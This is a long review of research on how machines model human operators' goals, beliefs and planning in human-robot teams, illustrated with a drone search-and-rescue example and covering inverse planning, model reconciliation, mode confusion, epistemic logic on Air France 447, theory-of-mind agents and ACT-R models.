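The choice of β could change what the machine does. Suppose that sending a second drone to the wrong place wastes ten minutes of searching. At 98%, the expected delay from acting on the inference is about 11 seconds, while at 73% it is 2 minutes and 41 seconds. If asking the operator where she is going took 30 seconds, the machine should ask at 73% but not at 98%. A machine with too high a β would therefore fail to ask when it should. Too low a β would lead it to ask unnecessary questions. With β at 0.25, the operator has to choose eight northern waypoints in a row before the probability reaches 98%, and she may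 have answered several such questions by then.

Counting one decision twice has about the same effect as setting β too high. If the operator drew both waypoints in a single stroke, the second adds little evidence to the first, and the probability of the ridge should stay closer to 88%.

One remedy is for the machine to estimate β along with the goal. If it starts by treating β values of 1 and 0.25 as equally likely, it gives the ridge a probability of 88% after the operator chooses two northern waypoints, which is between the two earlier answers. If the operator instead chooses one northern and one southern waypoint, the probability that β is 0.25 rises from 50% to 69%, so the machine's later inferences become more cautious.

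In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) used this method to keep a small drone away from a walking person. They interpret β as a measure of how well the model explains the person's behaviour at that moment, rather than how rational the person is. This is sensible, since someone who swerves round a puddle seems irrational only if the model leaves out the puddle. Their system keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates these probabilities every time the person moves. When β is probably low, the predicted positions spread out and the drone gives the person more room.

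Recordings of 48 walks by 16 people were replayed to a simulated drone that either estimated β or kept it fixed at 0.05 or 10. When people walked straight to a goal that the drone's software included, estimating β made little difference. When people had to avoid a coffee spill that was missing from the software's map, the drone that estimated β generally kept further away from them, and reached its own destination sooner, than the drones with fixed β. When people walked to a goal that the software did not include, the drone that estimated β kept about the same distance from them as the others did but reached its destination several seconds sooner.

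The two fixed values were deliberately extreme, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit a moderate fixed value would have given. The people also could not react to the drone, because their walks were recordings. An operator does react to her drones, and she may choose her next waypoint in response to what they have just done.

An estimate of β also needs to recover after an unusual episode. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022), the robot mixes a small share of its original estimate back into the current one at each step. Ten careless minutes would then affect how the machine interprets the person's behaviour less and less over the rest of the shift.

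### When the goal is not on the list

Bayes' rule divides the probability among the goals on the machine's list, even if the person is pursuing none of them. Suppose the drones' list contains only the ridge and the river, but the operator has heard on the radio that children are trapped in a school. Every waypoint she sets on the way to the school will count as evidence for the ridge or the river.

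A β of 0 would mean that neither listed goal explains her choices, so a low estimate of β can serve as a warning. Suppose the machine starts with a 90% probability that β is 1 and a 10% probability that it is 0. If she then chooses three northern and three southern waypoints, the probability that β is 0 rises to 60%. The machine still has no information about the school, but it has good reason to stop reassigning drones and ask her.

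*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a robot can detect that its software cannot represent a person's objective. Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee. The software could represent only a few objectives, such as staying away from a laptop or close to the table. When participants kept the cup away from the laptop, the software inferred the right objective with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which was not among those objectives, the software had low confidence in every objective.

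But the warning failed when participants started from a different position. Some paths that avoided the person's body now also happened to avoid the laptop, so the software inferred with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence again, because the other participants had passed close to the laptop.

The same could happen with the school. If it lies near the ridge, the operator's first two waypoints will both be in the north, and the machine will lower the probability that neither listed goal applies from 10% to about 7%, even though neither does. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect it to get worse as the list of possible objectives grows, because a longer list is more likely to contain a wrong objective that fits.

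Low confidence can at least keep the machine from learning the wrong objective. People could also correct Bobu and colleagues' robot by pushing it. When none of the objectives it could represent explained a push, the robot changed its objective less, although it did not discover what the person wanted. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) reports that making these smaller changes significantly reduced unintended learning from irrelevant corrections without impairing learning from relevant ones.

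Another proposal is to add goals to the list based on the person's actions. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes a model that infers which word someone is spelling by stacking lettered blocks. When the person puts "i" on "n", the model proposes "pink" as a possible goal, then uses inverse planning to test it against the moves that follow. A drone system could propose any large building near the operator's latest waypoints as a possible goal. It could then consider the school without anyone having guessed in advance that she might go there, provided the school was on the map.

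### When the person plans only a few steps ahead

Noisy rationality treats mistakes as random slips by someone who otherwise knows the best route, but many real mistakes come from limited planning. The operator may send a drone along the valley because it looks like the quickest way to the ridge, then find three waypoints later that the smoke is too thick and the drone has to turn back.

Suppose that entering the valley adds 10 minutes to a trip to the ridge but nothing to a trip to the river. With β at 1, choosing that waypoint makes the river about 22,000 times as likely as the ridge. The operator would have to choose five northern waypoints, each favouring the ridge by 2 minutes, to bring the odds back to even. But if she looks only two waypoints ahead, the valley seems equally good for both destinations, so her choice is not evidence for either.

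Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, directly model a person's limited planning. Their simulated planner explores a limited number of possible future states, follows the most promising partial plan, and plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The limit varies at random but is usually moderate, because very short plans are of little use and very long ones take too much effort. The inference software keeps a set of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan. It drops those that no longer fit the person's actions and extends the rest only when the person goes beyond them. This saves much computation, because the software doesn't have to find the best route to every goal in advance.

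They tested the limited-planning model in a maze where an agent needs keys to reach one of three gems and each key opens only one door. In one case, the agent picked up a key on the way to a gem, then turned back for another that it also needed. The standard noisy model kept giving a high probability to the wrong gem after the agent turned back, because it treats turning back as a plausible random error. The limited-planning model switched to the right gem. It also identified the goal of an agent that had used up its key too early and could no longer succeed. Ramírez and Geffner's cost comparison has trouble with such failures because it assumes that the person can still reach the goal.

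Eight people watched ten of these mazes and judged which gem the agent wanted. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the limited-planning model and 0.51 with the noisy one. This small pilot study measures whether a model's judgements match people's, not whether those judgements are correct. A better test of accuracy used paths from five people solving such problems themselves. Three quarters of the way through, the goal the model rated most probable was correct 79% of the time in the maze, which had three possible goals, and 73% of the time in a task of spelling one of five words with blocks.

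Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that their method still requires a finite list of goals. It also needs accurate information about what the person knows. An operator who had never heard about the smoke would enter the valley no matter how far ahead she planned, so the machine would have to model her beliefs as well as her planning.

### Choosing a plan that the operator expects

Inverse planning helps the machine infer the operator's goals, but she also has to understand the machine's plan. A drone may take a route that is best on its own map but looks like an error on hers. If she cancels it, the team loses the better route.

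The table gives three routes to the ridge. Smoke over the market has added 8 minutes to the first route, and fallen power lines near the station have added 4 minutes to the second. The drone has recorded both changes, but they are not on the operator's map.

| Route | Time on the operator's map | Time on the drone's map |
|---|---|---|
| Over the market | 10 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Past the station | 12 minutes | 16 minutes |
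| Round the quarry | 14 minutes | 14 minutes |

In explicable planning, the machine chooses a plan close to the one that the person expects. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) scores a plan's explicability by its distance from the nearest plan that would make sense in the person's model of the machine. For example, a drone's best route may be round the quarry when its operator expects it to fly over the market. An explicable drone would fly over the market, which takes 4 minutes longer than the best route but needs no explanation.

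Explicable planning has drawbacks beyond the 4 minutes. The operator still doesn't know about the smoke, so she may later fly another drone into it by hand. She also expects the trip to take 10 minutes, so when it takes 18 she may suspect a fault, even though the drone followed the route she expected.

### Explaining the plan instead

In model reconciliation, the machine keeps its own best plan and tells the person enough about the situation for that plan to become the best one in her model too. *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) describes the aim as closing the gap in cost between the machine's plan and the plan the person expects, with both costs calculated in the person's model.

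In the drone example, the gap starts at 4 minutes because the operator believes the quarry route takes 14 minutes and the market route 10. If the drone reports the smoke, she raises her estimate for the market route to 18 minutes. She then expects the drone to fly past the station, and the gap falls to 2 minutes. If the drone also reports the power lines, the quarry becomes her best route and the gap closes. The drone may have recorded thirty other changes to the district, but she needs only these two to see why it chose the quarry.

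The machine can also compromise by reporting only the smoke and flying past the station. The trip takes 18 minutes with no explanation, 16 with one fact and 14 with two. If the operator needs more than 2 minutes to take in each fact, explaining takes more time than it saves on this trip, although what she learns may be useful on the next one.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested these ideas with mock search-and-rescue maps. In their first study, 22 people played the robot and explained its routes by marking changes on a teammate's outdated map. The 12 who were not told to be brief mostly marked every difference. Most of the other 10, who had to use as little information as possible, gave just enough to show that the route was best, as the theory recommends. Participants were more certain that map changes were necessary than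 that they were sufficient. Some also gave other reasons, such as how the route's cost compared with that of a particular alternative.

In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were the best possible or only workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 each time they requested an explanation. After receiving an explanation, participants judged most of the routes correctly. They asked for explanations much less often when the route was already the best on their own map, but still did so about a third of the time.

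Chakraborti and colleagues attribute these requests partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to the effort of checking a route. The scoring could explain a good deal, because a right answer was worth 70 points more than a wrong one. An explanation was therefore worth 5 points if it raised the chance of being right by just over 7 percentage points. The effort of checking also matters for the drones, because the theory assumes that the operator can find the best route on her own map. If she can't, even an explicable plan may look doubtful to her.

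The study also shows how much explicability can raise the cost of a route. The robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed about 2.5 map changes to explain. Compromise routes averaged 8.5 with one change, and fully explicable routes averaged 16 with none. These averages come from different numbers of trials and not always from the same maps, so the ratios are only a rough guide. But they suggest that always doing what the operator expects could greatly increase route costs after a disaster, when many maps are out of date.

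Most participants said that the explanations helped and that they had come to trust the robot more. However, the robot's map was always correct. If a drone mistook dust for smoke, model reconciliation would copy the error onto the operator's map and make a bad route look like the best one. Evidence such as a picture of the supposed smoke would let the operator reject a false explanation, but the study did not test whether people do so. The study also gave the robot an exact copy of each participant's map. The same research group's 2017 paper calls acquiring such models of people perhaps the hardest problem in the field.

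### An assistant that completes the crew's plan

Strenzke and Schulte (2011), in *Modeling the Human Operator's Cognitive Process to Enable Assistant System Decisions*, avoid much of the difficulty of inferring plans by having their assistant read part of the plan directly. The assistant works with a helicopter crew transporting troops. One crew member controls several unmanned aircraft that scout the route, and enters their tasks one at a time into a mission system that the assistant can read.

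The plan is incomplete at any moment, so the assistant uses planning software to find the best way to complete it and assumes that this is what the operator intends. It then compares the result with its own reference plan. If the operator has missed a task or is late starting one, the assistant can alert her, for example by announcing that an aircraft needs its next task. At her request, it proposes a specific task, which she can accept by pressing a button. It can also offer its whole reference plan when the mission gains new goals, and at the highest level of intervention it can reallocate tasks.

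This works best when the crew and the machine already agree on the mission's goals. But assuming that the operator will complete her plan optimally amounts to giving her a very high β. If she deliberately leaves an aircraft idle, as a reserve in case the landing site comes under fire, the assistant will treat the idle time as an oversight and remind her to fill it. She can ignore the reminder, but if she is busy she might accept the proposal and lose her reserve.

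Strenzke and Schulte also wanted the assistant to step in only when the operator needed help, so they built statistical models to estimate her current task and workload from how she looked at and touched the screen. At that point, the models ran only on recorded data. Their presentation describes the design but gives no results from trials with crews, so it doesn't show how often the assistant's assumed plan matched the operator's actual plan or whether its advice improved missions.

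### A search-and-rescue platform for studying intent

*Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming* (Maben, Jena and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that is closer to the drone example. An operator searches for survivors with one aerial and one ground vehicle, and the software records her commands, her choice of camera and the state of both vehicles. The vehicles run on widely used autopilot software, which should make it easier to move from the simulator to real machines.

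The platform sorts an operator's intent into six levels. The highest is her understanding of the situation, followed by her goals, the trade-offs she is willing to make, her general plan, the commands she gives and the physical movements that result. In the example mission, the operator is driving the ground vehicle towards a survivor when debris blocks the way. She backs up and decides to save time by doing without the aerial vehicle. She then steers slowly around the debris because she now cares more about stability than speed, so her trade-offs and plan have changed while her goal has stayed the same.

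An inference system that models only goals might classify the retreat as a change of destination. If it also modelled preferences, it could identify the retreat as a careful detour and have the aerial vehicle inspect the route ahead.

Maben and colleagues list real-time inference of intent among the platform's capabilities, but they are still developing the Bayesian method that would estimate its probabilities. They demonstrate the recording and analysis on a single example mission and report no experiment with participants. They have not yet shown that the platform can infer an operator's intent correctly, or that help based on the inference would find survivors sooner. Some of the decisions it needs to infer may also be hard to detect, since an operator who chooses to manage without the aerial vehicle doesn't have to give any command.

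## Modelling what person and machine believe about each other

An operator can change her plan without giving a command, and she may not notice when a drone changes what it is doing. Suppose drone 4 is searching a housing block when its battery falls to 25% and its software sends it home. The operator, busy with another drone, believes drone 4 is still searching. Half an hour later she marks the block as searched, although no drone has photographed its northern half.

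Engineers call this mode confusion, a mismatch between the operator's mental model of a machine and the machine's actual state. Wang and Pinto report that it has contributed to many recent aviation incidents. A model of the operator's goals would not have predicted her mistake, because her goals were right throughout and she was wrong only about the drone.

### Two state machines

A state machine lists the modes a system can be in and the events that move it from one mode to another. To study mode confusion, a designer writes one state machine for the drone and a second for the drone as the operator imagines it. Both contain the modes "searching", "returning" and "charging". In the drone's machine, either an order or a low battery ends the search, but in the operator's version only an order does.

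| Event | Drone's actual mode | Mode in the operator's model |
|---|---|---|
| She assigns a block | Searching | Searching |
| The battery falls to 25% | Returning | Searching |
| The drone lands at the station | Charging | Searching |
| She orders it home | Charging | Returning |

Software can run the two machines side by side through every sequence of events and list the points at which they disagree. Some of these differences don't matter. If the drone climbs before it flies home, the operator can safely treat the climb and the flight as one mode. Wang and Pinto describe a rigorous definition in which mode confusion exists when the safety-relevant behaviour that the operator senses fails to "refine" her mental model. Roughly, this means that the machine can act, or fail to act, in a way that her model rules out.

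Drone 4 changes mode without a command and gives no clear sign that it has done so. Wang and Pinto list both among the design flaws that lead to mode confusion. Teaching the operator the battery rule would correct her state machine, but she would still need to see the battery level to apply the rule.

It is hard to find out what an operator's state machine contains. Some formal analyses avoid the problem by leaving out her beliefs and looking only for unexpected inputs that trigger a mode. Another proposal is to draft her mental model from questionnaires, then refine and check it until it is the smallest model she can work with safely. Wang and Pinto still consider it hard to extract an accurate mental model from a real operator.

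### Not knowing that one does not know

The state machines show that the operator is wrong about drone 4, but they represent her as always having a definite mode in mind. If her video feed had frozen, she would know that she didn't know what the drone was doing. She would probably check, whereas an operator who is confidently wrong has no reason to.

Epistemic logic can express this difference. It adds operators for "knows" (K) and "believes" (B) to ordinary logic. A person knows something if it is true in every situation that she cannot rule out, one of which is always the real one, so nobody can know a falsehood. Beliefs can be false. Let s stand for "drone 4 is still searching". The operator with the frozen feed satisfies

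K¬Ks

because she knows that she does not know s. The confused operator satisfies

¬s ∧ Bs

because s is false and she believes it. Ahrenbach (2018), in *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer*, uses a version of the logic in which more follows from this:

1. Since s is false, she does not know it: ¬Ks.
2. People who believe something also believe that they know it, so BKs.
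3. If she knew that she did not know s, she would also believe that she did not know it, which contradicts step 2. Therefore ¬K¬Ks.

She does not know that drone 4 is searching, and she is unaware that she does not know it. The second claim is an assumption about people, and it fits firm convictions better than guesses.

Nested operators can also describe what each partner believes about the other. If the drone's software has an accurate model of its human operator, it can represent that she believes s and send her a correction. Once she reads the message, she knows that the drone has left. Until she acknowledges it, the drone doesn't know that she knows, so it cannot tell whether to repeat the message.

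### An operator who draws every conclusion

The standard logic has a serious flaw as a model of people, because it assumes that they know everything that follows from what they know. Suppose the operator has read that drone 4's battery is at 24%, and she learned in training that drones return at 25%. In every situation compatible with both facts, the drone is on its way home, so by the logic's definition of knowledge she knows that it is. A real operator watching six feeds may never put the two facts together.

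The modelled person knows every logical truth and every consequence of what she knows, however long the proof, a problem called logical omniscience. A designer who relies on such a model could conclude that displaying the battery level is enough to prevent mode confusion.

Wang and Pinto cite three solutions. With Hintikka's "impossible possible worlds", a person can consider situations possible even if they break the laws of logic, such as one in which the battery is at 24%, the rule holds and the drone is still searching. Under algorithmic knowledge, a person knows only what a specified procedure can work out from her information. The third replaces classical logic with a weaker one in which fewer conclusions follow. Other researchers have extended epistemic logic to represent forgetting.

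All of these can stop the unwanted inference, but the modeller still has to find out which inferences a busy operator makes. Algorithmic knowledge is probably the most useful to a designer because its procedure can be tested experimentally. For example, the procedure might combine two facts only if both were on the screen within the last 30 seconds, and a simulator study could test whether operators behave that way.

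### What logic adds to the Air France 447 inquiry

The best-known applications to a human operator concern Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people aboard. France's accident investigation authority, the BEA, led the inquiry and published its *Final Report* in 2012, although Wang and Pinto write that one formal analysis duplicated a conclusion of the US National Transportation Safety Board.

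According to BEA, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, so the measured speeds disagreed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to "alternate law", a mode in which some protections against stalling no longer apply. Control inputs then destabilised the flight path, and the crew did not connect the loss of airspeed information with the procedure for it. The aircraft stalled, and the crew failed to recognise the stall or recover from it, according to the summary of the findings in Flying's *The Final Chapter*.

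Ahrenbach analyses the moment when the pilot pulled the nose up sharply. In his model, every action has a condition that makes it safe, and a pilot acts only if he believes that the condition holds. For this action, the aircraft must be in its normal control mode and the airspeed readings must agree on cruising speed, but neither was the case. The pilot therefore held a false belief, and by the same three steps as for the drone operator, he did not know that he did not know. Ahrenbach verified the proof with Coq, a program that checks each step. He derives the same result for two other accidents. One is Copa flight 201 in 1992, whose captain rolled the aircraft 80 degrees to the right because a faulty attitude indicator made him believe it was banking left.

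The proof is valid, but it depends mostly on the assumption that pilots act only when they believe it is safe. Given that assumption, every unsafe action by any pilot implies the same ignorance. Ahrenbach says the pilot's inputs can only be explained by a mistaken belief that the aircraft was in its normal mode, but a startled pilot might also pull back without forming any belief about the mode. The logic also keeps the rules that produce omniscience, although Ahrenbach presents it as more realistic than most.

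It is more promising as a design for a monitor. When an operator takes an action whose safety condition is false, the computer could infer what information she is missing, display it, and dim less important information until she corrects the action. Ahrenbach was building a prototype. On the rescue mission, the monitor could respond when the operator marked a half-photographed block as searched. It would be useful even if she had only clicked on the wrong block.

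The second analysis, *A Computationally Grounded, Weighted Doxastic Logic* (Chen, Primiero and colleagues, 2015), replaces all-or-nothing belief with degrees. It takes the situations a person cannot tell apart and defines her degree of belief in a statement as the share of them in which the statement is true. If the operator's screen looks the same in 40 possible states of drone 4, and the drone is returning in 2 of them, her degree of belief that it is returning is 5%. An icon showing the drone's mode would let her tell those 2 states from the other 38.

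Chen and colleagues adapted an existing simulation of the flight, added sensor failures, and found about 160,000 states that the aircraft could reach. In 25 of these, the aircraft was stalling but the pilot's degree of belief in a stall was below 5%. It was below 1.5% in 5 of the 25, where the speed sensor had failed, the nose was up, and the aircraft was flying so slowly that the stall warning had switched off. Lowering the nose would have been correct, but it would have raised the speed and set off the warning again. Chen and colleagues suggest an extra indicator for a stall at very low speed.

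These percentages do not measure what a pilot would think. The simulation had no failure rates, so every state counts equally, and dividing "low speed" into two bands could change the result. A degree of 100% is also the same as knowledge in this model, so the model cannot represent a pilot who is certain that a stalling aircraft is flying normally.

The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds during the accident, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, but the crew did not recognise the stall. In the model, a warning always means a stall, so a pilot who hears it should be able to rule out every other state and know that the aircraft is stalling. The model can explain confusion while the warning is silent, but during those 54 seconds it has the same problem of omniscience.

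Both analyses take their facts from the BEA's inquiry, so neither is independent evidence about the cause of the crash. Chen and colleagues say their model is not meant to represent the accident accurately. The BEA had already recommended a review of how the stall warning works at very low speeds. The formal methods add a way to search a design for similar hazards before anyone flies it. Once the states had been generated, checking them all for an unrecognised stall took less than 8 seconds.

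### Predicting a partner's next choice

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what another agent believes, wants and intends. In the logic, those inferences concern facts such as the drone's mode. Partners who act at the same time must also predict each other's choices, and each partner's choice may depend on what they predict the other will do.

Level-k reasoning, which economists developed for competitive games, limits how far these predictions go. A level-0 player chooses at random. A level-1 player makes the best choice assuming that others are at level 0, a level-2 player assumes that others are at level 1, and so on. A pair should therefore coordinate well when one partner reasons exactly one level above the other, because the higher-level partner's assumption is then correct.

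In *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind*, Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez (2025) tested this idea with a medic and a firefighter who each choose one of two rooms in a burning building. The rooms differ in size, distance and fire. The team's score depends on how many victims it rescues, and the medic can rescue more people when the firefighter is in the same room to suppress the fire.

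For example, suppose both rooms have a fire intensity of 8 and a distance of 100. By the task's formulas, the medic alone can rescue 20 people and the firefighter 27, so the team scores 47 if they separate. If they go to the same room, the medic can rescue 52 and the team 79, but no more than the room contains. They should therefore stay together for a room of size 400, which contains 75 people, but separate for a room of size 200, which contains only about 18. Each partner then has to predict where the other will go, because either way of separating scores 47.

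The researchers built artificial partners using instance-based learning, a theory that people make choices based on the outcomes they remember. The level-1 agent learned how its own choice of room related to the team's score and ignored its partner. The level-2 agent modelled its partner as a level-1 agent, used that model to predict the partner's room, and chose the best response. After each trial, it updated the model with the room the partner had actually chosen.

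In simulations, pairs with one agent at each level did best. Their advantage was clearest on trials that required them to separate and smaller on trials that required them to stay together. They had no advantage when one room was best regardless of the partner's choice.

The researchers recruited 240 people online and kept 194 after excluding those who failed attention checks or gave nonsensical answers. Each played 90 trials, 30 of each type, with a level-1 agent, a level-2 agent, an agent that chose at random, or one that chose optimally. The researchers hid the partner's choices so that people would act as level-1 players, which should have suited the level-2 agent. Scores range from 0 for the worst possible result on each trial to 1 for the best.

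| Person's partner | Average team score |
|---|---|
| Random agent | 0.54 |
| Level-1 agent | 0.65 |
| Level-2 agent | 0.64 |
| Optimal agent | 0.86 |

The level-2 agent gave no detectable advantage over the level-1 agent (p = 0.246). The optimal agent's score shows that a partner could have helped considerably, so the task was not simply too easy.

Seow and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the level-2 agent predicted people badly. Its internal model used default memory settings and, even at the end of the experiment, matched people's choices at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At that accuracy, even an agent that knew the payoffs perfectly would have gone to the wrong room on about a third of the trials that required the partners to separate.

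To test this explanation, the researchers fitted the model's settings to each person, which raised the match to 80% by the fifth block of three trials. They then replayed people's recorded choices to level-2 agents that used the fitted models. On the trials that required separating, these agents' advantage over the default versions grew as the experiment went on.

That supports the explanation but probably overstates the benefit. The researchers fitted the settings to the same choices the agents had to predict, whereas a real partner would have to estimate the settings as it went along. The recorded people also could not react to their new partner, as Seow and colleagues point out.

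Their second explanation is that people may have reasoned above level 1, even without seeing what their partner did. If so, the level-2 agent's basic assumption about them was wrong, and better memory settings would only partly fix the problem. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

### Feeling understood without doing better

In that experiment, people could not see what their partner was doing. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied a setting in which both partners could watch and respond to each other. A person and an agent built on the language model GPT-4o mini prepared burgers in a shared simulated kitchen. At regular intervals, one module of the agent wrote a short description of the person's habits and plans, such as a preference for the most urgent orders, and the agent used it to adjust its behaviour.

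The researchers kept data from 68 participants, who each played three games with this module on and three with it off. Participants did not know which agent had it. They were in four groups, which differed in who could send messages. The table shows the average of participants' best scores.

| Who could send messages | Without the theory-of-mind module | With the module |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 |
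| The agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| The person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |

The module made no significant difference to the scores. Participants nevertheless felt the agent understood them better when the module was on, and this effect was modest but statistically clear. Messages did not help either, and teams in which both partners could send them scored lowest. Most people sent less than one message per game on average, and many said they judged the agent by what it did because reading and writing messages took too much attention.

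Zhang and colleagues had first tested the agent with a scripted partner. It averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without it. They call this a significant improvement, but each average comes from only ten games, and scores varied widely. The difference is about 1.6 standard errors and could easily be chance, so it is unclear whether the module stopped helping when the partner was a person or never helped much.

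*Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025) also shows why favourable opinions are weak evidence. It examined how teams of three people on simulated bomb-disposal missions saw artificial advisers that were designed to infer their mental states and give advice by text. Teams whose members had more potential for the task or for teamwork rated the advisers more highly, but the team's performance had no significant effect on those ratings. The analysis concerns perceptions, so it does not establish whether the advisers' theory of mind improved the missions. The paper's review of earlier, more controlled experiments found no conclusive evidence that artificial theory of mind meaningfully improves performance or interaction.

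### Partner models that nobody designed

A machine may also learn to model its partner without a dedicated module. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from one moment to the next, to cook with a varied population of artificial partners. The researchers did not design or reward the networks to represent those partners. But when a network could influence its partner by controlling who did what, they found structured information in its internal states about how good each partner was at each task.

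Mon-Williams and colleagues report that even networks with very limited observations adapted to new partners, delivering an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for recurrent networks trained with a single partner and 1.08 for networks without memory. Memory has other uses in a kitchen, so the last comparison does not show how much modelling the partner helped.

These networks learned about their partners' abilities, which is much less than a theory of mind. They might learn that a partner is slow at chopping onions, but the results do not show that they could represent a partner's false belief about where the onions are. The partners were also software. Training a drone system this way would require a great many missions with people, or simulated operators realistic enough to replace them.

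### When is theory of mind worth having?

Gurney, a researcher at the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies, argues in *Thoughts on Five Years at ICT* (2025) that theory of mind helps only in some tasks. It may be unnecessary when game theory gives a clear solution to the interaction, but becomes essential when the interaction is too complex to solve. These are hypotheses that his group is testing.

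Some of the evidence fits the idea that modelling a partner helps only when the task rewards prediction. In the burning building, the simulated level-2 agent had no advantage when one room was best whatever the partner did. The recurrent networks formed partner models only when they could use them. But a task that rewards prediction is not enough. People's choices mattered to their partners in both the burning building and the kitchen, yet neither theory-of-mind agent raised the team's score. The machine's model of the person also has to be accurate, and there must be no simpler arrangement that achieves the same result. For example, if the medic always took the nearer room when the two had to separate, neither partner would need to predict anything.

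The simpler arrangement is for drone 4 to announce every return. A model of the operator's beliefs could reduce interruptions by leaving out messages that tell her what she already knows. If each message takes 3 seconds of her time and an unnoticed return makes the team spend 2 minutes searching, the drone should stay silent only when the probability that she is unaware of its return is below 3/120, or 2.5%. A model that was right about her 65% of the time would rarely justify that much confidence, so the drone should send the message.

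## Building the model and fitting it to a particular operator

In the burning-building experiment, the artificial partner's model matched people's choices much better after the researchers fitted its memory settings to each person, without changing its equations. So a designer needs not only a theory of how people choose, but also a way to turn that theory into a working model and fit the model to one operator.

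### The order of work

Building the model starts with a task analysis, which lists what the operator sees, decides and does. Strategic tasks need more than a list of clicks, so analysts also do a cognitive task analysis, which records what the operator has to know. They usually ask experienced operators to talk through past cases. They might find that the drone operator compares a doubtful image with an earlier one of the same building before she overturns a label. A model without that step could not predict the harm from a new interface that hid the earlier images.

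The designer then chooses a family of models that can produce the quantity the design depends on, and decides which parameters to fix in advance. Published research can supply the time it takes to press a mouse button, but the designer has to estimate the operator's sensitivity to survivors in dusty images from data on people doing this task.

Ordinary logs rarely contain enough of the cases needed to fit the model to one operator. If 5% of images contain survivors, an operator who judges 200 images sees about 10 with survivors. If her true hit rate is 77%, her measured rate would have a standard error of 13 percentage points. A training session with more survivors would give a better estimate of her sensitivity, but it might also make her more willing to say "survivor", so the criterion measured in training may not apply to the mission.

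Fitting means searching for the parameter values that make the recorded choices most probable. Before collecting any data, the designer can simulate operators whose parameters are known and check that the fitting procedure recovers them. The procedure may fail because two parameters have the same effect. For example, an operator may be slow to accept a label because she reads slowly or because she recalls slowly, and response times alone may not be enough to tell which.

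In practice the steps repeat. In *Robotics Operator Manager ACT-R Model and Validation*, Cassenti and Schaefer used a "model-test-model" approach to study someone who coordinates several robots searching for explosives.

### One cycle of a cognitive architecture

ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought – Rational) is one of the most widely used cognitive architectures. It has separate modules for functions such as vision, memory and movement, and each module exchanges information with the rest through a buffer that holds one item at a time. Knowledge of how to do things takes the form of IF–THEN rules, known as productions. A cycle, which normally represents 50 milliseconds, selects one rule and carries it out. Suppose the simulated operator has just looked at drone 4's battery reading:

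1. The goal buffer contains "monitor drone 4", and the visual buffer contains "battery 24%".
2. The program compares the buffers with the conditions of every rule. Two rules match: "if a battery reading is in view, recall what it means" and "if the map looks normal, move to the next drone".
3. The program chooses the rule with the higher utility, a number that reflects how well the rule has worked before, plus some random noise.
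4. The chosen rule sends a request to memory, and the next cycle begins.

The memory request takes additional time. In ACT-R's standard equation,

retrieval time = F e^(−A)

where A is the activation of the memory, calculated much as in instance-based learning, which took the idea from ACT-R. If F is 1 second, a memory with an activation of 0.5 takes 0.6 seconds to retrieve, and one with an activation of −0.5 takes 1.6 seconds. Below a threshold, retrieval fails. The simulated operator can therefore read the battery level without ever connecting it with the rule that sends drones home at 25%, so the model avoids the logical omniscience of epistemic logic.

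A designer can trace each predicted delay or error to a particular step and change the display to help with that step. The drawback is the labour of writing the rules. The simulated operator cannot use a strategy that the modeller has not written down, even if real operators use it. Fuchs and colleagues report that researchers have used cognitive models to predict how quickly a driver can take over from an automated car, given what the driver is doing at the time. That task is defined well enough for the modeller to specify most of the relevant rules.

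### An ACT-R model for reallocating tasks

An autonomous manager is software that moves tasks between team members as their workload or performance changes. It has to predict the effects of possible changes, such as whether an operator who is doing badly would recover with one fewer task. *A Cognitive Model for Guiding Automation* (Stevens, Fisher and Frame, 2023) describes an ACT-R model built to help with such predictions and compares it with eight people on a laboratory version of intelligence analysis.

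Participants waited for a coloured letter to appear, searched for it on a crowded screen and listened for its name on noisy radio channels. They then decided whether to act, based on whether the two searches agreed and whether the information was reliable. Each person spent 30 minutes on an easy version of the task and 30 on a hard one. The simulated person went through the same steps, guessing when it could not recall the right decision rule.

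The order of the four subtasks by accuracy and by speed was the same for the model as for people, and both were slower on the hard version. Matching the order is a lenient test, since a random order of four subtasks is right one time in 24. The researchers had also given the model weaker memories of the decision rules than of the key presses because they expected the rules to be harder to learn, and this probably helped to make decisions its least accurate subtask. The model made more errors on the hard version of two subtasks, but difficulty had no significant effect on participants' accuracy.

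The workload predictions have even less support. The model estimates workload from the activity of its modules, and this measure was 22% higher on the hard version, but participants' own ratings hardly differed. The printed averages are 59.0 for the hard version and 60.1 for the easy one, although the paper's text describes the hard version as slightly more demanding.

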